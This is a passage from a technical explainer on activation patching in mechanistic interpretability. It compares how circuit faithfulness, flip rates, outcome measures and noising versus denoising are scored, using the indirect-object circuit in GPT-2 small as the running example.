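They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the two heads that oppose the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Tests on random subsets and whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, as expected. Under the greedy search, however, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

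### What takes the place of the rest of the network

A researcher can't run a circuit by itself without supplying something in place of the other components, because later components take the outputs of earlier ones as their input. Every faithfulness score therefore comes from a large patching experiment that overwrites everything outside the circuit at once. Success has the opposite meaning from validity in a counterfactual explanation, since here the output should stay the same. There are several common choices of replacement:

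- Zero: the researcher sets the outside activations to 0. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant.
- Mean: she uses the average activation over a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, which removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps what such sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next.
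- Resampled: she copies the activations from one other prompt, as in an ordinary patch.
- Learned: she trains a constant for each component so that the circuit's output stays as close as possible to the model's. Some of the credit for a good score may then belong to the constants.

In *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) evaluate circuits with resampled values. They cite the argument that each component then takes only values it would have on a real input. This is true of each component outside the circuit individually, but their combination with the circuit's own activations may still be a state that no prompt produces, as with the patched king and queen sentence.

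The choice between zeroing and resampling can also change which circuit is correct. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, so how it works is already known. The transformer computes the proportion of x's among the letters so far. One connection from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the letters. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so the circuit has to include it. Resampling preserves the information, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit can leave the connection out. An earlier comparison scored three automatic search methods against the zeroing circuit, although the methods relied on resampling or an approximation to it, and they seemed to fall short. Miller and colleagues adapted two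 of the methods to work on connections and scored all three against the resampling circuit, which each method recovered perfectly.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect-object circuit while varying the details of the test. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

Resampled values gave lower scores than means, but the difference was statistically significant only when whole heads were replaced, not single connections. Replacing connections gave much higher scores than replacing heads. The version of the test that best fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis replaces connections and respects token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, which means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the model does, and that isn't a good result. Using more sentences to compute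 the means also gave higher scores.

The order of averaging also affected the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Wang and colleagues average first and then divide, which gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit.

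The numbers in this example are invented, but real scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Those extremes probably come from prompts on which the model's own logit difference is close to zero, so they are little use for judging the circuit. The ordinary spread is more worrying, because scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but misses it on many individual sentences. The average gives little assurance to anyone who wants to explain one particular answer, as a counterfactual explanation does.

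Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit. They don't recommend a single method, because different replacement values correspond to different tasks. When the replacement values are zeros, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, but when they are means over similar sentences, it only has to select the right name.

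### Tests that a circuit can fail

No set threshold determines whether a score of 87% is high enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced scores with statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*.

Their equivalence test compares the circuit and the model prompt by prompt. Each should outscore the other about half the time, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Their independence test removes the circuit from the model and checks whether the scores of what remains are statistically unrelated to the full model's. For minimality, they add random paths to the circuit, assume these are useless, and measure how much removing a connection from them matters. The circuit fails if even one of its own connections does not matter more than most of the useless ones.

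The tests covered two circuits built into a model by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. Among the discovered circuits, the induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, the docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

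| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

None of the four discovered circuits passes all three tests. The two from GPT-2 small pass none of them, and the other two, the induction and docstring circuits, come from toy transformers.

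These tests can be too strict. A circuit that fell short of the model by a tiny amount on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, because it would never outscore the model. The minimality test removes one connection at a time from an otherwise intact circuit, without first removing a set $K$ of other components as Wang and colleagues do, so it can reject a connection that serves as a backup. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about 50% in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Some of these connections may be superfluous, but others may be backups that completeness requires. The equivalence and independence tests can also be too lenient, because a circuit passes when the data don't show a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss one.

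In a more lenient comparison, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the entire model, so they are not arbitrary selections. But removing either circuit with resampled values did more damage than removing the whole model, which makes little sense if damage measures importance. This didn't happen when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead.

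### Scoring the search methods

Mueller and colleagues designed their benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits, and fixed many of the choices, including the source prompts, that had made earlier scores hard to compare. Faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every component replaced. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means that it matches the model.

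Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the connections, the benchmark's two metrics are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, and 0 is best. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 1.5, the CPR would be an excellent 1.5 and the CMD a poor 0.5. CPR is suited to finding whatever helps the model answer correctly, while CMD is suited to describing what the model does, including the heads that make the correct answer less likely.

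Both metrics combine faithfulness with minimality, since a method scores well if its small circuits are already faithful. But the reward for small circuits is slight, because sizes up to 1% of the connections make up only 1% of the range of $k$, while sizes above 50% make up half of it. Neither metric tests completeness, because neither removes parts of the circuit from the model.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, randomly chosen circuits had a CMD of 0.75. A fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection got 0.03 with resampled values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with learned constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark itself evaluates with resampled values. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the same task, and measured how reliably each method ranked connections inside the circuit above those outside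 it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Here resampled values did worst, with 0.73 against 0.78 for means and 0.77 for learned constants. Patching every connection individually had the best CMD on GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, worse than guessing. The two tests used different models, and individual patching was run on fewer examples, but the results still give some reason to doubt that the circuit whose output best matches the model's also has the right parts.

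*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports results for eight methods from three teams on this part of the benchmark. One team kept only connections whose effect had a consistent sign across resamples of the training data, and made two other improvements to the selection. It reached a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in the larger Qwen-2.5, where the baselines left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, it did worse than the best baseline, scoring 0.45 against 0.09. Another team averaged the importance scores of four methods and got a CPR of 2.43 in GPT-2 small. Its circuits therefore favoured the correct name far more strongly than the model does, so this approach is useful for finding helpful components, but the circuits don't match the model's behaviour closely.

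### Whether a faithful circuit makes the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small gets the indirect object wrong on fewer than 1% of sentences, so a circuit can answer differently from the model on nearly all of those it gets wrong with little effect on the circuit's average score. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) split the prompts by whether the full model answered correctly, and counted how often the circuit gave exactly the same answer as the model in each group. For this task, they used 10,000 sentences that the model gets right and 884 that it gets wrong. The results for Wang and colleagues' 26 heads were as follows.

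| Replacement values | Faithfulness (1 = the model) | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampled | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Learned | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

There are only two candidate names, so a circuit that doesn't repeat the model's error gives the correct answer. With means or learned constants, the circuit comes close to always picking the right name, which would score 100% and 0% in the last two columns. The circuit explains how the model could do the task, but it does the task better than the model does. Circuits from three automatic methods had the same weakness. With means, these circuits and the 26 heads matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors, even though the automatic methods were meant to match the model's full output, including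 its mistakes.

Circuits may reproduce errors less often than right answers because errors tend to be close calls that any small disturbance could flip. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer on which the model's top two options were about equally close. For the 26 heads with means, agreement was still 94.9% on right answers and 14.8% on errors. The explanation is more plausible for science questions in larger models. In one circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1's connections, agreement on right answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, below the 54.9% on errors. The docstring task also had exceptions, including one circuit that reproduced more of the errors (69.4%) than of the right answers (65.6%).

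To find out what the indirect-object circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add at particular positions and chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong, the share of these errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Some improvement was to be expected because the search rewarded additions for reproducing errors, but random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the subject's name, with the same drop in agreement on right answers, reproduced 20.4%.

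The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. For these errors, Zhang and colleagues took the information that the added heads had read from the object word (such as "bone" in "gave a bone to") and replaced it with what the heads would have read from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. The object word has no role in Wang and colleagues' account, in which the model selects the name that occurs only once.

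## If a patch changes the answer, what does that show?

The obvious equivalent of validity for a patch is that the model switches to the answer the experimenter intended. Some researchers count these switches, while others measure how far the output moved or how often it matched a hypothesis's prediction.

### Three ways to score a patch

The simplest score is yes or no. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports how often the model's top token after a patch differs from its top token before it, whatever the new token is. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) counts only flips to the label that the hypothesis predicts, such as from "dog" to "cat". This second count is closer to validity, since a loan applicant wants an approval, not just any change in the bank's reply.

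The normalised effect is a matter of degree, so a patch can score well without changing the answer.

The third score, interchange intervention accuracy, needs a hypothesis. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that she thinks the network implements, and says which site in the network holds each of the algorithm's variables. For each pair of base and source inputs, she swaps the activation at the site, makes the same swap in the algorithm, and checks whether the two outputs agree:

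$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps where network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) treats this as a graded measure of how well the algorithm describes the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of what the measure adds to ordinary testing. A network takes two truth values and gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. The algorithm has two internal variables, and each allows 16 ordered pairs of base and source, which makes 32 swaps. The network and the algorithm disagree on 6 of them, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. The network therefore doesn't quite implement the algorithm, even though its answers are all correct. Training it on the swaps raised the accuracy to 100% without changing its behaviour.

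The score also gives credit when a swap correctly leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose an algorithm answers "true" only if both of its inputs are true, and the hypothesis is that a certain site holds the first input. A swap should change the answer only if the base's second input is true and the source's first input differs from the base's, which happens in 4 of the 16 pairs. A patch at a site with no connection to the output never changes the answer, so it gets the other 12 pairs right and scores 75%. An accuracy therefore means little without the score of an unconnected site for comparison.

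*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* avoids this problem by using only pairs for which the predicted answer differs from the original. However, a test limited to these pairs can't detect a patch that changes answers it should have left alone.

### When the scores disagree

The patch in the king and queen example closed 75% of the gap, and the answer changed from "he" to "she". The table compares it with patches on two other invented pairs of prompts. A positive logit difference means the model answers "she".

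| Pair | Base run | Source run | Patched run | Normalised effect | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and queen | −3 | +3 | +1.5 | 4.5/6 = 0.75 | yes |
| Confident base run | −5 | +1 | −0.5 | 4.5/6 = 0.75 | no |
| Hesitant base run | −1 | +5 | +0.5 | 1.5/6 = 0.25 | yes |

In the second row the logit difference moves most of the way and the answer stays "he". A count of flips records a failure, and so does interchange intervention accuracy if the hypothesis predicts "she". In the third row a patch with a third of the effect succeeds. The answer flips when

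$$\text{effect} > \frac{-LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{base}}}$$

which comes to 0.5, 0.83 and 0.17 for the three rows. So a flip depends partly on how sure the model was to begin with, which has nothing to do with the site.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) encountered this difference with a related kind of intervention. It edited a model's internal representation of whether a verb is inside a relative clause, using sentences where the model preferred the wrong verb form. The edit flipped the preference in up to 30% of cases. The paper's main measure was the probability of an error, which is more sensitive because it can change while the preference stays the same.

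Graded effects are unreliable when the base and source runs give nearly the same logit difference, because the normalised effect is then divided by almost zero. In one test, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) dropped 27 of 256 pairs of prompts for this reason. A large effect can also come from a bug. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found effects of about 1 at every layer of one model, and 1.38 on control prompts, and traced them to a software mismatch that had copied a nearly final state into every layer. A normalised effect can legitimately exceed 1 when a patch overshoots, although the paper argues otherwise, but an effect that is the same at every layer is a good reason to check the code.

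The logit difference also doesn't show which of the two logits moved. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) patched activations at three positions, on prompts where a definition in the text competes with a word's familiar meaning. When all three activations came from the same item, the patch restored the model's preference for the answer that fits the definition, and the familiar answer's logit fell by 3.1 to 11.1. When one activation came from an unrelated item, the familiar answer's logit fell at least as much, by 5.3 to 13.7. But the logit of the answer that fits the definition also fell, by 7.6 to 16.9, and the average preference for that answer was lower than before the patch in all five models. A researcher who looked only at the familiar answer's logit would have judged both patches successful.

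### Which outcome measure to use

Zhang and Nanda systematically compared measures and found that the choice of measure can change where a behaviour seems to be located. In their test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they patched MLPs at each token of the subject, such as the name of a landmark. When they corrupted prompts by swapping words, the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle tokens if they measured probability, but only 1.22 times if they measured the logit difference. With random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect on probability but the middle tokens had the larger effect on the logit difference.

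Probability can also miss components that push against the right answer, such as the two opposing heads in the "John and Mary" circuit. In the corrupted run, the average probability of the original name was already down to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one of the heads lowered it by 0.022, short of the detection threshold of about 0.027. When a stronger corruption left a probability of only 0.0005, this measure missed both heads, but the logit difference could still find them. Another reason Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference is that a head that raises every name's logit equally doesn't change it, and they don't want to count such a head as part of the circuit.

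How the prompt was corrupted mattered as much. On normal prompts, the name movers give 58% of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they split it between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that steer the name movers away from the wrong name. This brought back the whole logit difference (an effect of 1.04) when they had swapped words, but only about half of it (0.49) when they had added noise, so the same heads would look twice as important in the first experiment. The choice of words to swap also mattered. Swapping the second "John" missed most of the name movers, whereas changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique.

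These experiments covered only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. In a much narrower later check, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) compared the right answer's logit, the rival's logit and the difference between them, and found no significant difference in the information flow they revealed. All three are based on logits, so this doesn't conflict with Zhang and Nanda's warning about probability. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) reports two scores together, which seems sensible. One is whether the right answer becomes the top of four options, and the other is how much its logit changed relative to the average change across all four.

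### A component can matter without changing the answer

Suppose that two parts of a network, $A_1$ and $A_2$, feed a third part, which determines the output. Each sends 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, give simple formulas for three ways of combining them, where $x$ is the sum of the two signals and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0:

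- AND gate: $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$, which is 1 only if both parts are on.
- OR gate: $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is 1 if at least one part is on.
- ADDER gate: $\text{ReLU}(x)$, with $A_2$ sending 1.5 instead of 1, so that each part contributes separately.

Noising switches off one part in the clean run, and denoising switches on one part in the corrupted run. The outputs are as follows.

| Gate | Clean run | Noise $A_1$ | Noise $A_2$ | Corrupted run | Denoise $A_1$ | Denoise $A_2$ |
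|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

For the AND gate, noising either part destroys the output, while denoising either part alone does nothing. The reverse is true for the OR gate. A researcher who only noised would conclude that neither part of the OR gate matters, although together they produce the whole output. For the ADDER gate, noising and denoising each reveal both parts.

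Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that patching a later layer can restore the answer while an earlier component it depends on is still corrupted. For example, a model might complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron that responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron's clean activation restores the answer even if the head is still corrupted, because that activation already contains what the head contributed. The neuron's clean value is therefore sufficient for the answer, although the head was necessary to produce it.

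*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for an idealised model. Whether patching a component flips a decision depends on the contrast between what the component carries on the two prompts, while the effect of removing it depends on what it carries on one prompt. Neither quantity limits the other. If several components each carry enough contrast, patching any one flips the decision, but removing any one doesn't. A patch can also overshoot in this situation, with an effect above 1.

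*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports results like this in real models. Patching restored answers that harmless changes to a question had upset in 43 of 60 cases for Llama-3, 3 of 60 for Mistral and none of 60 for Qwen. The paper's explanation is that in Mistral and Qwen the disturbance spreads through redundant pathways. If any one of these pathways is enough to produce the wrong answer (an OR gate for the error), all of them have to be repaired to get the right one (an AND gate for the correct answer). That would explain why denoising restored so few answers, even though it is supposed to be good at finding redundant parts. The explanation is still a conjecture, but Qwen's zero doesn't mean that nothing inside the model was responsible. In a separate experiment on whole types of component, interventions on its MLPs recovered 29 of 60 answers and interventions on attention recovered 24.

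### Patching in both directions

Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates. A greedy search finds only one part, because once it removes the first, the second becomes indispensable. The part it keeps depends on the order in which it tries them.

Chen and colleagues ran three search methods on GPT-2 small, using both noising and denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect, but this only weakly confirms the label, because a connection is labelled OR only if noising has failed to find it.

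Chen and colleagues also built circuits by adding the scores from the two directions, and compared these with noising circuits that had the same number of connections, from 100 to 5,000. On all three tasks, removing the combined circuit did more damage, so it had captured more of what the model uses. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. But they were only about as faithful as the noising circuits, except with the search method that misses OR gates entirely. Chen and colleagues admit that this similarity makes it hard to show that their circuits are better. Their theory also predicts it, because one working half of an OR gate is enough to reproduce the output.

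The labels fit what researchers already knew about the "John and Mary" circuit. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, and OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function. But the labels depend on how many connections the researcher keeps in each direction. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER connections appear only in the noising circuit and are wrongly labelled AND. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the two circuits the same size, but this assumes that the right cut-offs would produce circuits of equal size.

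### Missed causes and broken chains

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that the OR gate is an instance of an old problem in philosophy. Researchers who patch networks usually assume that one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose that Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle if she had missed, much as GPT-2 small's backup heads can take over when the heads they back up are disabled.

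One reply is that effects in networks come in degrees, so a redundant component will still have a small effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of a lost component's effect, leaving 30% that a researcher could detect. Mueller answers that researchers generally keep only the components whose effect passes some threshold, so each component is still either included or left out.

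Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several causes produce the same effect, their contributions usually add together. The OR connections that Chen and colleagues later described could be examples of overdetermination, but the output would look much the same if one connection were only a backup for the other.

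Mueller's second problem is that causal dependence isn't always transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. She ducked because of the boulder, and she survived because she ducked, but the boulder isn't why she survived, since she would have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, patching component A may change component B, and patching B may change the answer, even though patching A doesn't change the answer. If researchers keep only components that affect the answer, they leave out A and lose the explanation of how B got its value.

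This happened in a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. One feature in layer 3 promoted the next number, but nothing in the circuit fed into it. Mueller repeated the search with this feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's answer. In the new circuit, features that detect particular numbers feed features that detect lists of numbers, and then features that detect increasing sequences. The circuit also contained a feature that responds to numbers inside citations, which may be there only because of the texts used for the search. Tracing every local dependence would add many components like this one.

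### What a flip does support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often claim too much when a patch flips the answer. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. The lowest rung is association, such as whether an activation predicts that a model will refuse a request. The middle rung is intervention, such as whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses across a set of prompts. The top rung is the counterfactual, such as whether changing the activation would have made the model refuse one particular prompt. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one, and Joshi and colleagues put patching on the middle rung. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that the wording of about half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported.

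Their example of a top-rung question starts with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". What would it have answered if its activation at layer 5 had been the one that "The Colosseum is in" produces? Pearl's method for such questions has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer from what happened which background factors were at work.
2. Action: change the variable in question.
3. Prediction: work out the result with the same background factors in place.

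Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary patching carries out only the second step. The other two need a structural model, which specifies how all the variables depend on one another.

This is a serious obstacle in medicine. If a patient took a drug and recovered, nobody can rerun that week without the drug while keeping her diet, immune system and luck the same. A trial on other patients gives only an average. But in a network, the weights and the prompt determine every activation, so there are no unknown background factors to infer. The network's code is the structural model. An experimenter can run the Eiffel Tower prompt again, overwrite layer 5 and let the remaining layers compute the answer, which completes all three steps. If the model picks its tokens at random, the experimenter can compare logits instead. Mueller, who also co-wrote the position paper, wrote in 2024 that counterfactuals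 are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers have complete control over the computation.

Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching coincides with a true counterfactual. For a claim about one prompt, one site and one exact replacement activation, it always seems to. This claim is even more secure than the claim about averages because a single run settles it, whereas an average has to be estimated from a sample of prompts and can hide differences between them. An average effect of 0.5 could mean that every patch closed half the gap, or that half of the patches closed all of it and the rest did nothing.

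Their warning applies much more strongly to claims that go beyond the exact activation. "The model would have said Rome if it had taken the tower for the Colosseum" is a claim about a concept, so it needs evidence that the layer 5 activation carries this concept and little else. Whether the model needed a particular head depends on what would have replaced the head's output. Calling that head the mechanism also implies that no other part could have had the same effect, which is false if the head is one of two inputs to an OR gate. The patch may even have changed the answer through a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs.

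Rerunning the same patch can't answer any of these questions, because it will produce the same flip every time. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both noising and denoising as one practical step. Interchange intervention accuracy is a stricter test, because the hypothesis has to predict the result of every swap, including swaps that should not change the answer.

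## How close should the patched state be to the original?

Advice to a loan applicant is usually easier to act on when it calls for small changes, but nobody has to act on a patch, so proximity needs a different justification in activation patching. The best one is that a component's importance depends on what the rest of the network is doing. This dependence can distort a patching result more when the two prompts put the network in very different states.

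### Two distances

A patching experiment involves two distances, one between the base and source prompts and one between the activations they produce at the patched site. One can be large when the other is small. Replacing the second "John" with "Mike" in "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" changes only one word. But the name no longer repeats, so the output of the heads that detect repeated names could change at that position about as much as it ever does. Translating "The Colosseum is in" into Italian changes nearly every word, yet it may barely change an activation that identifies the landmark. At positions before the first changed word, the activation distance is exactly zero, however different the rest of the prompts are.

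The simplest way to measure the distance between two prompts is to count the changed words. By this measure, changing "king" to "queen" is as large a change as changing "king" to "carburettor". A researcher could instead count how many task variables change, such as the landmark or the language, but she would first have to decide which variables matter.

Activation distance is usually the length of the difference between the two vectors, written $\|\delta\|$. Raw lengths aren't comparable across models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a median of 0.73 for attention heads in GPT-2 small and 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B. Each distance therefore has to be divided by a scale, as with income and age on the loan form. A natural choice is the typical distance between the activations that unrelated prompts produce at the same site. If that distance is 12, a patch that moves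 the activation by 3 has a scaled distance of 0.25.

Length can still be misleading when the patch replaces the whole residual stream. Layer normalisation rescales the stream's vector to a standard length before it enters a component. Doubling the vector therefore moves it far but hardly changes the next component's input, while rotating it without changing its length can change that input a lot. *AtP* (2024), a study of fast estimates of patching effects, analyses such patches using the angle between the two vectors as well as their lengths. The angle matters less for a single head, whose output is normally a small part of the stream.

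### One component, two effects

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the main argument for proximity. They use causal mediation analysis, which asks how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate variable. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt and $M$ the component. $Y(a)$ is the output on the clean prompt, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output when the model runs on the clean prompt but the component has its corrupted activation. Noising measures the natural indirect effect:

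$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

Denoising measures what they call the pure indirect effect:

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

(Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, used the names differently, so it is safer to say which run was patched.) Researchers average both over many prompts. The two effects differ by an interaction term:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')$$

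Suppose a network's output is $m_1 + m_2 + m_1 m_2$, and that both parts are at 0 on the corrupted prompt and at $d$ on the clean one. Denoising changes $m_1$ from 0 to $d$ while $m_2$ stays at 0, which raises the output by $d$. Noising changes $m_1$ from $d$ to 0 while $m_2$ stays at $d$, which lowers the output by $d + d^2$. The extra $d^2$ comes from the interaction between $m_1$ and $m_2$.

| $d$ | Effect of $m_1$ with $m_2$ at 0 | Effect of $m_1$ with $m_2$ at $d$ | Gap as a share of $d$ |
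|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 200% |

At $d = 0.1$ the two directions of patching give nearly the same effect for $m_1$, so a researcher can report a single number. At $d = 2$ the two effects differ by a factor of three, so one number is not enough, although both are correct. Denoising also measures the component against a particular background, the one the corrupted prompt produces, even though the word "pure" suggests that it isolates the component.

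The gates in the previous section are extreme cases. The interaction is +1 for the AND gate, where only noising has an effect, −1 for the OR gate, where only denoising does, and 0 for the ADDER gate.

### How the interaction depends on distance

Patching replaces the output of one transformer component, but the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer still carry information from the base prompt to later layers. Those layers combine this information with the patched output in ways that aren't simply additive.

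Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the difference in everything that bypasses it. Let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the final output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\text{INT}| \leq \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

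Here $\nabla^2 \Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, which describes how sharply the output curves as the stream changes. $\bar{H}$ is its average over the parallelogram whose corners are the states in the four runs, and the maximum is taken over the same region. The theorem requires $\Psi$ to be twice continuously differentiable, which is true of the usual transformer operations, such as softmax and layer normalisation. The interaction is zero if either the component or its bypass is the same on both prompts, or if their effects add up. In the two-part example the relevant second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the interaction is $d \times 1 \times d$, which equals the limit.

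The inequality gives only an upper bound on the interaction. When the curvature is moderate, a patched state close to the original keeps the interaction small. The interaction can also be small when the patched state is far away, because the function might have little curvature in those directions.

The ceiling also depends on two distances, and a smaller patch reduces only one of them. Suppose $m_1$ moves from 0 to 0.1, but $m_2$ moves from 0 to 2. The change in $m_1$ adds 0.1 when $m_2$ is 0 and 0.3 when $m_2$ is 2, so the gap is still 200% of the smaller effect. Making the patch smaller reduces the effect and the interaction together. To reduce the interaction's share, the researcher has to bring the rest of the network's state closer too, which usually means choosing a closer source prompt. A proximity score based only on the patched activation would not measure that second distance.

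The experiments fit the theorem. Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of several heads in the "John and Mary" circuit towards their values on the other prompt, and the interaction grew with the distance. As with the theorem, this doesn't show that the interaction becomes a larger share of each head's whole effect, because the whole effect would normally grow too.

A comparison across tasks gives limited evidence on whether the distance between the original and corrupted prompts affects patching results. For each task, attention heads were ranked once by noising and once by denoising. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.51, for "John and Mary" sentences whose corrupted versions contained new names, to 0.989, for a subject–verb agreement task whose prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The tasks also differ in other ways, so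 distance may not explain all of this range.

### Two rankings of the same heads

The "John and Mary" circuit shows how misleading a single direction can be. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the clean prompt's template but used new names, none of them repeated. The table gives the average effects of five heads on the logit difference and their ranks among all 144 heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

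| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | copies the right name | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | steers the copying heads away from "John" | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
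| L10H7 | opposes the right name | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

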